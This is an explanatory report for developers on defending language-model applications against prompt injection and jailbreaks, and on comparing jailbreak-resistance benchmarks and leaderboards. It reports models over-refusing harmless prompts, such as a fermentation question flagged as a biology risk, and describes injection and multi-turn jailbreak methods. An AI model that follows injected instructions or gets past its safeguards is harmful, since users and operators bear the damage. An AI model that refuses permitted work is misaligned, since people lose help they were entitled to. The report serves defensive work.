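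Encoding can't stop the text inside the field from influencing the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two related defences, marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Marking is still worth doing because it takes very little effort, but the 1% figure doesn't justify giving the model access to a bank account.

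Marking also stopped some human attackers in a contest. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. They knew which defences they faced and tried to make the assistant send an email that its user hadn't requested. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and the email had to include a confidential profit forecast, 53% of teams that tried eventually got past the marking, but only 17% got past the marking and all the attack detectors together.

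In a second round with stronger defences, nobody beat all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed several defences at once and dropped the task with the confidential figure, so the results don't show which change helped most.

### Giving outsiders less room

A shorter message leaves less room for manipulation, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends limiting both input and output length. A pupil asking about a story rarely needs more than 100 words. But one successful email in the contest was shorter than that and read like a hurried note from a colleague, so a length limit won't stop every attack.

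Limiting how much untrusted text the model reads at once may also help. With GPT-4o-mini, attacking teams had the lowest success rate when the assistant read only two emails. This is weak evidence for a limit, because the attacker's email was also in a different position than in the versions with ten emails.

Fixed choices leave users much less room for jailbreaks than free text does. A tutoring application, for example, can offer menus for the book and chapter, so that the pupil types only the question. The server has to reject any value that isn't on the menu, because a user can alter what the browser sends. But a pupil with a book from home may not find it on the menu.

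The developer can also restrict what the model produces from untrusted text. For product reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest processing each review separately and recording only whether it fits set categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary code then adds up the results. Among 200 reviews of a toaster, one malicious review can change each total by at most one. If the model read all 200 together, that review could change the entire summary.

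This design doesn't stop someone from posting 50 fake reviews, but shops had that problem before they used language models. The design also loses anything the categories don't cover. If several buyers say that the toaster smells of burning plastic, the summary won't mention it unless one of the categories covers safety complaints.

A developer can restrict an application's replies to checked material. OpenAI suggests sending a customer to the best-matching support article instead of generating a new answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea to a chatbot for medicine leaflets. It uses the model to find relevant passages but shows the user only the leaflet's own words, so it can't invent a dose. A manipulated search could still leave out a warning, so the developer might display the main warnings whatever the search returns.

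### Screening text before other people see it

A review or persona may reach thousands of people, so it makes sense for the developer to check it slowly and carefully before publishing it. Running ten test conversations for every chat message would add a lot of work, but running ten for a persona that will take part in 5,000 conversations would add little.

Character.AI makes new personas public by default, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). The researchers verified that a basic keyword filter checks what creators enter, but they still found a chatbot described as a "pedophile", which they reported. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), which collected more than 3 million of the site's characters, reports that some claimed to be therapists and invited users to discuss subjects such as self-harm. A keyword filter would have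 trouble catching these, because supportive and dangerous characters can use the same words.

Even a careful check of the description would miss problems that appear only in conversation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested two Character.AI companions chosen for their neutrality, avoiding names such as "Alice the Bully". Simulated users took them through 25 scenarios, and the researchers classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful. The scenarios included hostile and high-risk messages, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. A platform should still test how a persona replies before publishing it and keep checking its replies afterwards.

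A sensible default would be to keep a new persona private until it passes the check, and to repeat the check whenever its author edits it. Otherwise an author could get a friendly librarian persona approved and then change its description to something harmful.

The developer can record which outside text each piece of stored model output came from. If an AI tutor's note about a pupil relied on an uploaded file, the code can then keep treating the note as untrusted. Screening must also cover links and images in replies, because either can carry private data to an outside server. The application can display only those that point to sites the developer has approved.

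### Limiting what the model can read and do

Filters and marking are meant to stop the model from following an outsider's instructions, and limits on access reduce the harm if it follows them anyway. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, a model reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the developer would let that stranger do.

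Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of three abilities within a session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it. An email assistant could follow this rule by reading only mail from trusted senders, having no access to private data, or sending messages only to trusted recipients or after human approval.

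An imaginary furniture shop has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, replies and issues refunds. It receives 10,000 emails a month, of which 100 contain an attack. A filter catches 90 of those, and the model follows the attacker's instructions in half of the remaining ten, so five attacks succeed. We can use these invented numbers to compare two ways of building the assistant.

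| | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Orders it can read | Those of all 50,000 customers | Those of the customer whose email it is answering |
| Where it can send replies | Any address | The address on that customer's account |
| Refunds it can issue | Any amount, to any card | Up to £30 once per order, to the card that paid |
| Worst result of five successful attacks | 50,000 customers' records leaked and unlimited refunds | £150 in refunds and five bad replies |

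If the model has broad access, a single successful attack can leak the whole customer database, so even a filter that misses one attack in 1,000 may be inadequate. Narrow access could keep the damage small even without a filter. The model would follow the instructions in 50 emails, which could cost the shop £1,500 in refunds, but no customer would receive another customer's records.

These limits work only if ordinary code enforces them. A system prompt instruction such as "never refund more than £30" is not enough, because text in the email could lead the model to ignore it. The code also has to identify the customer without relying on the model's judgement. Then, if an attacker forges the sender's address, the reply still goes to the real customer and the refund to the card that paid for the order.

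The narrow design still has all three abilities by a strict reading of Meta's rule, because a refund changes something outside the conversation. The shop could require a person to approve every refund, or accept the small loss. Approval works well for ten refunds a day but poorly for 500. Both Meta and Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that people sometimes approve things without checking them properly.

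Some assistants can choose their actions before reading any untrusted text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and email the boss, and the code blocks any other action. A malicious calendar entry can alter the text of the email but can't change who receives it. This doesn't work for the furniture shop, because the customer's email is itself the request. The shop can instead have the model choose from a short list of permitted actions.

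In the email contest, every successful attack had to make the assistant send a message to the same outside address. Code that let the assistant write only to approved contacts would have stopped all of these attacks, regardless of how the attacker phrased the email or which model read it.

Withholding information works the same way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) hid secrets in a model's input and used an automated attacker to extract them. Over more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's code, which examined replies before delivering them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets that the developer can specify in advance. But the reading tutor doesn't need tomorrow's test answers in its input, so the code that checks replies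 can hold them instead.

Limited access won't prevent every harmful result. The furniture assistant can still tell a customer that a broken chair is safe to sit on, and Meta says its rule doesn't cover misinformation in a reply. The output checks still have to deal with false replies like this one.

### Connecting requests to accounts

Requiring users to log in lets a developer connect repeated attempts to one person and suspend the account. OpenAI recommends this for most services and says that asking for a credit card or identity document reduces risk further. A login requirement helps most with chat messages, uploads and personas, because the attacker usually needs an account to submit them. It does nothing about the author of a malicious web page, who never opens an account.

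Rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given period, slow down repeated attempts. In the email contest, successful teams had first made an average of 89 submissions against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as a judge. At 30 attempts a day, those would take about 3 and 17 days. The number of attempts varied greatly between teams. Someone with ten accounts could also work ten times as fast.

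Limiting attempts can help a strong model too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested resisted 87% of attacks when the automated attacker could make 150 queries, but 66% at the highest query limit tested. A developer can also count blocked requests and failed tool calls separately from ordinary use. This helps distinguish a pupil who sends 30 questions about a story, and is probably studying, from one who triggers 30 refusals and needs a closer look.

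The provider can't normally tell a developer's users apart, so OpenAI lets developers attach a safety identifier, a stable code for the individual user, to each request. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* recommends creating it by hashing the username or email address, which turns the text into a code that nobody can directly convert back. If someone tries a product without logging in, the developer can send a session identifier instead.

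Safety identifiers are optional, but if a tutoring service leaves them out, a few users who keep sending high-risk requests could make it unavailable to every school that uses it. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

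OpenAI can use identifiers to block the individual instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar choice for its models with advanced hacking abilities. The whole organisation may temporarily lose access unless it provides identifiers, in which case OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI says the system may sometimes flag legitimate security work, and customers can appeal.

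The GPT-5 checks currently focus on suspicious biology and chemistry, so a reading tutor is unlikely to trigger them. A general homework helper for older pupils is more likely to do so. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier for GPT-5, so a chemistry student blocked by mistake may have no easy way to regain access. The developer is also expected to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so giving the student a new identifier could look like evasion.

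### Privacy and anonymous access

Hashing an email address may not hide whose it is, because anyone who has a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation, or by giving each user a random code and keeping the list that connects codes to people. The hash or code still links all of one person's requests, and the requests themselves may contain a name or a medical problem.

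Keeping records to investigate attacks creates a similar conflict. David C suggests that developers may need to log the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. For a tutor, these logs could show in detail what a child finds difficult or confides. The developer can keep full text only for flagged conversations, delete it after a fixed period, and restrict who may read it. Shorter retention makes slow attacks harder to investigate, but catching a few more people who cheat on tests would not justify keeping every child's conversations for years.

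Requiring login can also drive away the people a service is meant to help. Someone who wants information about domestic violence may be afraid to create an account on a shared computer. Session identifiers preserve more anonymity but give weaker protection, since a blocked user may be able to start a new session.

The amount of identification an application requires should depend on what it can do. A service that only shows checked articles about domestic violence can reasonably let users stay anonymous, with limits on text length and request rates. If it also lets people message a caseworker or open a stored file, it should require login for those functions alone. Schools can often avoid choosing between anonymity and identification because they already know their pupils. The school can keep the names and give the tutoring company a random code for each pupil, so that a teacher can follow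 up a serious incident without the company or OpenAI learning who the child is.

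## What it means for a model to resist jailbreaks

A tutoring service that suspends accounts after 30 refusals relies on a jailbreak usually taking more than 30 attempts. That number depends partly on the model, so a developer choosing among several needs to know which is hardest to jailbreak. Published tests measure this in different ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

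### Four measures

| Measure | What the testers record | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that produced the harmful output | How often does an attack work? |
| Expert time to a jailbreak | Hours a skilled person needs to find one | How much skilled work does the first success take? |
| Cost to find a universal jailbreak | Estimated spending before a search finds a reusable jailbreak | How much money does a reusable attack take? |
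| Resilience Gap | Share of safe replies without attacks, minus the share under attack | How much do attacks worsen the system's behaviour? |

In calculating the attack success rate, *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), counts an attempt as successful if a judge decides that the reply does what the original harmful request asked for. The judge may be a person or another language model.

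The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a skilled red-teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The measure helps show how a determined attacker would fare against a new model, but it covers only the time needed to find a jailbreak, which later users can copy.

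*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by automated search. The search combines 67 techniques into candidate jailbreaks, tries each on a few requests, and continues only with those that do well. A candidate counts as universal in a domain, such as chemical weapons, if it works on at least 75% of 72 requests. In simplified form, the cost is the price of testing one candidate divided by the share of candidates that are universal. If a test costs $2 and one candidate in 50 is universal, finding one costs about $100. If no candidate is universal, the search gives only a lower bound on the cost. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so it is better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

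The Resilience Gap comes from MLCommons, an industry association that builds benchmarks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define it as:

Resilience Gap = safe share without attacks − safe share under attack

Researchers sent 1,200 hazardous requests in 12 categories to 39 open-weight text models, then repeated the test with each request rewritten as a series of attacks. The average share of safe replies fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. No model did better under attack, and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

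A category can have a small gap and still score poorly under attack. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, at 6.41 points, but also the lowest share of safe replies under attack, at 52.87%, because only 59.28% were safe without attacks. Hate had the largest gap, at 25.71 points, yet 63.19% of replies were still safe under attack. The score under attack is therefore the first figure for a developer to check, and the gap shows how far a test without attacks would have overstated it.

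This benchmark can't yet help anyone choose a model, because MLCommons withheld the names of the models it tested, including on its public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

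| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99% | nearly 100% |

If each jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose testers make 50 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. They could accurately report a success rate of 2% per attempt or about 64% per request. A developer comparing two models needs to check that both rates were calculated the same way.

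The formula can also overstate the risk. A 2% average might mean that the model always answers two of the 100 requests and never answers the other 98, so trying again doesn't help. Xu and colleagues propose reporting the standard deviation of the success rates across requests, which they call attack stability. It is 0 if every request has a 2% success rate, and 14 percentage points if two requests always succeed and the rest never do.

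Most attacks probably fall between these extremes, so the most useful figure for a developer is the success rate after the number of attempts the application allows. In the tutoring service that suspends accounts after 30 refusals, if each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about a 45% chance per account of succeeding at least once.

### Harms, attackers and graders

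A model's resistance to jailbreaks can vary greatly with the type of harm tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's testers needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer worried about sexual content or bullying should expect closer to ten minutes, even if the provider advertises strong resistance to bioweapons requests.

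A model's score depends just as much on which attacks are tried. Nearly every tactic that Goel and colleagues tested lowered at least one model's share of safe replies by more than 30 points, but the weakest had almost no effect on average. The benchmark gives every tactic equal weight. If five tactics each lower a model's score by 40 points, the average drop is 40, but adding five that have no effect reduces it to 20 without making the model any safer.

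Old attacks can also make a model look more resistant than it is, because providers patch prompts that have circulated widely. Timm and colleagues therefore adapted public techniques instead of copying them. They left out methods that keep revising an attack in response to the model's replies, because running these on so many candidates would have cost too much. They say that passing their test doesn't guarantee security. Even with fixed attacks, results depend on who chooses them. On the weaker models, combinations picked by an expert yielded roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random ones.

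A test's results also depend on its grader. Goel and colleagues used a single language model as the grader and checked it on replies to attack prompts. It labeled 17.1% of the harmful replies safe and 29.7% of the safe replies harmful. If those error rates held throughout the attack test, the measured safe share of 60.07% would correspond to a true share of about 81%.

The grader must have marked a smaller share of safe replies as harmful in the test without attacks. If it had marked 29.7% of them as harmful there, the average score could not have exceeded 70.3%, but it was 79.89%. Part of the 19.81-point gap may therefore come from the grader's extra errors on replies to attacks, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. Goel and colleagues consider the grader stable enough to separate stronger models from weaker ones, but not accurate enough for the finished benchmark.

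The grading in FAR.AI's test errs the other way. On 600 replies that people had also labelled, it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to be graded as working on 75%, the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues have therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks and overestimated the cost of finding one.

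Even a perfect judge of whether a model complied with a harmful request wouldn't measure how dangerous its reply is. AISI notes that a compliant reply may be inaccurate or too technical for a novice to use.

### One prompt or a conversation

The largest recent comparison of single prompts with conversations is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from Cisco, which sells security products. It tested 15 closed models, whose weights the provider keeps private: five from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, three from Amazon, one from Google, and one from xAI that was counted twice, with its reasoning mode on and off.

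Each model received 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. In the multi-turn test, an attacker could adapt to the model's replies, for example by adopting a role or escalating gradually. This test comprised 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. The table gives the attack success rate per prompt in the first column and per attack in the second.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
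|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Four other Claude models | at most 3.64% | 12.97% to 16.20% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% |
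| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The remaining two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half the rate of the larger GPT-5.4. Small differences in the multi-turn column, such as those among the six models between 11% and 14%, could easily be due to chance.

The models ranked very differently on single prompts and in multi-turn conversations. Gemini 3 Pro did better than every Nova and Grok model on single prompts, but in conversations only Grok with reasoning off did worse. Nova 2 Lite failed on a third of single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models. GPT-5.4 looked as strong as the Claude models on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it about 1.5 to 2.2 times as often as against them.

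Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok by nearly 45 percentage points. A developer who turns reasoning off to save time or money may lose much of the resistance measured with it on. Success also depended far more on the model than on the attack strategy. Average success rates for the five main strategies ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, while the best and worst models were at least 79.51 points apart within each strategy.

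Conley and Chang don't establish why the Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts. The single prompts included profanity, hate speech and specialised advice, and the two tests seem to have covered different mixes of requests. If so, some of the difference in rates comes from what the attackers asked for, and adding turns may not have made the Nova models safer. Cisco also chose many of the prompts because they tend to get past safeguards, so none of these rates estimates how often a model fails in ordinary conversations.

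The multi-turn rate also doesn't determine how many conversations included a successful attack. If the attacks and conversations were divided equally among the 15 models, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations, and about 52 of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Those 52 could have occurred in as few as about 11 conversations or as many as 52, so the share of conversations with a successful attack could be anywhere from 11% to 54%.

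Conley and Chang suggest that companies review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. That rule would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the best multi-turn result, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold. A developer of a chat application would do better to set a limit on the multi-turn rate than on the difference.

Cisco benefits if customers conclude that models need extra protection, and Conley and Chang relied on Cisco's own success labels without rechecking them. Still, the general finding fits what happened with the talking toys, which behaved worse as conversations went on. The single-prompt column may matter more for a tool that summarises one review at a time, while the multi-turn column is the better guide for a tutor or a toy. The exact multi-turn ranking is already becoming outdated, as Timm and colleagues were testing newer Claude, GPT and Grok models by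 July 2026.

### What an API customer receives

A test may reach the model alone, the model behind the provider's filters, or a finished consumer product.

When testers run an open-weight model themselves, they measure the model alone. A developer who downloads the same model also gets it without a provider's filter. A test of the ChatGPT app also covers OpenAI's instructions to the model and any protections built into the app, so the failure rate could be too high or too low for a tutor built on the same model.

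An API customer receives the model and any filters the provider applies to API traffic, but not the app's instructions or any optional filter that nobody has switched on. Timm and colleagues tested through the providers' APIs, so their set-up closely matches what a developer buys. Conley and Chang describe their results as the model's behaviour without system prompts or content filters. But outsiders can reach closed models only through a hosted service, where Timm and colleagues say providers usually add defences. Cisco's figures therefore probably include any filter that a provider never turns off.

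The same model can come with different filters from different sellers. Results from a test through OpenAI's own API, for example, may not apply to a GPT model bought through Azure, which applies Microsoft's filter. Developers should look for a test that used the same seller, model version and reasoning setting as their application.

An API test also can't separate the model's resistance from the filter's. A strong result on chemical weapons could come almost entirely from a narrow filter, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, that doesn't cover cheating or bullying. On those subjects, a reading tutor app would be protected only by the model's refusal training and the developer's own checks.

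### Weaknesses in common practice

Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them judged attacks by success rate alone. Many also covered few attacks and few models. An attack that worked on last year's version of a model may fail on this year's, so old results can make a model look weaker than it is. Testing only with old attacks can make it look stronger. The tests Xu and colleagues ran are also dated, since their review appeared in 2026 but its ten models start with GPT-3.5-Turbo from 2023 and include none released after 2025.

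Two of the additional measures that Xu and colleagues propose would help a developer considering a change of model. One is the transfer ratio, which is an attack's success rate on a second model divided by its success rate on the model it was designed for. If an attack works 40% of the time on a toy's current model and 30% of the time on the proposed replacement, the ratio is 0.75, and switching would prevent only a quarter of the successes.

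Attack overhead measures the tokens and time an attack uses. Two attacks might each succeed 10% of the time, one after a single message and the other after an hour of automated searching. A school should worry more about the first, because any pupil could use it.

A safety score can also rise just because a model has become more capable. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general ability, including benchmarks that use a fixed set of attacks. The correlation was much weaker for tests in which the attack adapts to the model. Davies reports that in AISI's data, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. A developer therefore can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to jailbreak.

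### Reading resistance beside over-refusal

Any measure of resistance needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, taken from the same model at the same settings. A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would be useless, yet it would have an attack success rate of zero and a Resilience Gap of zero, and no amount of money spent on attacks would produce a jailbreak.

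Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, built the benchmark *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote its 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each with a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. One adversarial prompt is a request for a modern version of a famous 1950 robbery in which the thieves defeat today's security systems. Its counterpart is a request for only an account of the original robbery.

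Each adversarial prompt has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains particular harmful details. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers, so a score of 40 could mean that two in five replies contained all the harmful details or that every reply contained some of them. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

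The table gives five of the results from Scale AI's *Fortress*, a leaderboard last updated in September 2025. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning on | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 version | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

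Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 had the lowest risk scores, and the difference between them was within the margin of error. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about one harmless prompt in five, nearly three times as many as o3. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about equally few harmless prompts, yet Gemini's risk score was more than twice as high. The models therefore differed not only in how often they refused but also in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

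These scores are out of date and shouldn't guide a purchase now. The experts developed their prompts against models available in March and April 2025, which may have disadvantaged those models relative to later ones. Scale AI has also published the 500 prompts, so developers may have trained newer models on them.

The over-refusal scores probably still understated the problem. Many of the harmless prompts are easy to tell from their harmful partners. For example, a request for a nerve agent is paired with a question about how to make aspirin. A reply that avoids an outright refusal but says nothing useful could also pass. The developer of a history tutor could write harder pairs, such as a request to explain why people joined the Nazi party and a request for a leaflet that would persuade classmates to join one today.

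## Which models have resisted better in tests

The AI Security Leaderboard, by Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, is the most careful public comparison of flagship models newer than those in Scale AI's table. It covers only requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, so a school choosing a model for a reading tutor also needs other evidence.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026. They used 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for narrow technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

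Each model was attacked with 1,500 jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 at random from known techniques, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. Each jailbreak was first tried on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, it was tried on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, it was tried on all 72 requests in the domain. It counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

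The table gives the number of jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and the estimated cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random jailbreaks (of 1,000) | Expert jailbreaks (of 500) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

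On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. So an experienced attacker would probably spend much less than the table indicates.

The two low costs appear to be the money spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what one attacker would spend before finding the first universal jailbreak in a particular domain. This estimate accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. Outside biology, it is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the quick first screening would pay several times as much. The models ranked in the same order at every setting they tried.

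Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore goes too far in claiming that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The biology result suggests that both companies know how to protect a subject when they choose to. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave said biology is better protected because developers started there and because its dangerous questions are easier to identify. In chemistry, the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, and much of it also has ordinary industrial uses.

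#### What finding no jailbreak means

The lower bound of $14,200 is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer can't use it to tell which is stronger. It is also a small sum for a criminal group or a government.

The toolkit can build more than 100 million different jailbreaks. If one in 1,000 of them were universal for Claude Fable 5, there would be more than 100,000 universal jailbreaks, but a random sample of 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of containing none. The 500 expert jailbreaks make the result more convincing because they worked so well against Grok and Gemini.

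The 75% requirement can also hide partial failures. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of the chemical requests wouldn't be counted, so a model with a count of zero may still have given dangerous answers. This matters to developers who would regard even one such answer as a disaster.

The automatic grader adds some uncertainty. People checked 200 replies to jailbreak attempts on two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks. That is reassuring about the models, but with no successful jailbreaks in the sample, the check couldn't measure how often the grader would miss one on a model of this kind.

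The test left out adaptive attacks, but Gleave estimated in an interview that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so neither company's safeguards are unbreakable.

#### Other versions and settings

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous flagships, also had no universal jailbreaks, so a developer upgrading from either would gain nothing measurable on this test. Moving from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 removed the ten universal jailbreaks the expert had found in biology, but the newer model had as many or more in the other four domains.

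All the models had reasoning turned on, and most ran at or near their highest reasoning level. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the first round with reasoning set to medium. The test doesn't show how well they would do with it set to low.

The leaderboard ranks models only by resistance and doesn't score over-refusal. Strong biology safeguards can flag harmless questions. Gleave said that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as a biology risk and switched him to an Opus model. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, so a company building a home-brewing assistant should test Fable 5 on its own customers' questions before choosing it for its security.

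### How long government experts took

Davies, of the UK's AI Security Institute, said in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried. FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks is compatible with this. The institute's experts spend hours looking for new attacks on one model, whereas FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks. The two groups also tested different models, since Davies spoke before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out.

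The time the team needed to jailbreak a model rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes, using a public attack that the team already knew, and the second took over seven hours. Among the latest models at the time, some providers' models took about 30 minutes and others' took about five hours.

The subject of the request made an even larger difference. On the same model, jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms. That is a difference of about 30 times, compared with about ten times between providers. These figures are rough, and Davies called time a crude measure, but they suggest that a developer worried about harassment or sexual content might gain less from changing provider than the results on weapons would imply.

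Davies attributes the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in extra classifiers and training. Later results support his view that general ability matters little. Gemini 3.1 Pro was its company's flagship but did badly in FAR.AI's test. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, found in July that the latest flagships scored roughly 38% to 53% on general performance. On CASI, its security index, where higher is better, scores ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

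Davies didn't say which models his times came from, so the times can't help a developer choose a model. They are more useful for deciding how much to rely on any model. If experts can get harmful content on an unprotected subject in ten minutes, the developer's own output check has to cover that subject.

### Why GPT-5.6 looks strong in one test and weak in another

The same month FAR.AI published its results, 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* listed GPT-5.6 as the third most vulnerable of 22 models. 0DIN collects jailbreaks from outside security researchers, checks them and runs them against models on the market. It reported that 617 of 1,697 attacks (36%) had worked on GPT-5.6.

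The two tests differ in several ways.

| | FAR.AI | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6, variant not given |
| Harms | Weapons and cyberattacks | Not listed with the rankings |
| Attacks | Random and expert combinations of known techniques | Individual exploits that researchers found and submitted |
| What counts | A jailbreak that works on at least 75% of a domain's requests | Each attack that succeeds |

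The last difference could explain the whole conflict. If each of FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks had worked on half of the requests, the average attack success rate would have been 50%, but none of the jailbreaks would have been universal. A third of one tester's attacks can therefore succeed against a model that still passes the other's test.

The choice of attacks probably affects the results too. 0DIN rejected 82% of submissions and accepts only exploits it has validated, so its set consists of attacks that researchers got to work, probably on a popular model. If many of those researchers had been looking for weaknesses in GPT models, the set would make GPT models look worse than models that fewer people had attacked. FAR.AI's random combinations, by contrast, include many techniques that do little or nothing.

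Filters may explain much of the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers it uses in production and use fixed prompts designed to beat earlier GPT models. If the 59% comes from a test of that kind, GPT-5.6 Sol can often fail without those filters, which would help explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the same domain through the API.

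FAR.AI's result is more relevant to a chemistry homework helper, because chemistry is within those filters' scope. For a tutor where the concern is bullying, the filters may not apply, and 0DIN's 36% is a useful warning. It isn't an estimate of how often pupils would succeed, though, since few pupils would have 1,697 tested exploits to try.

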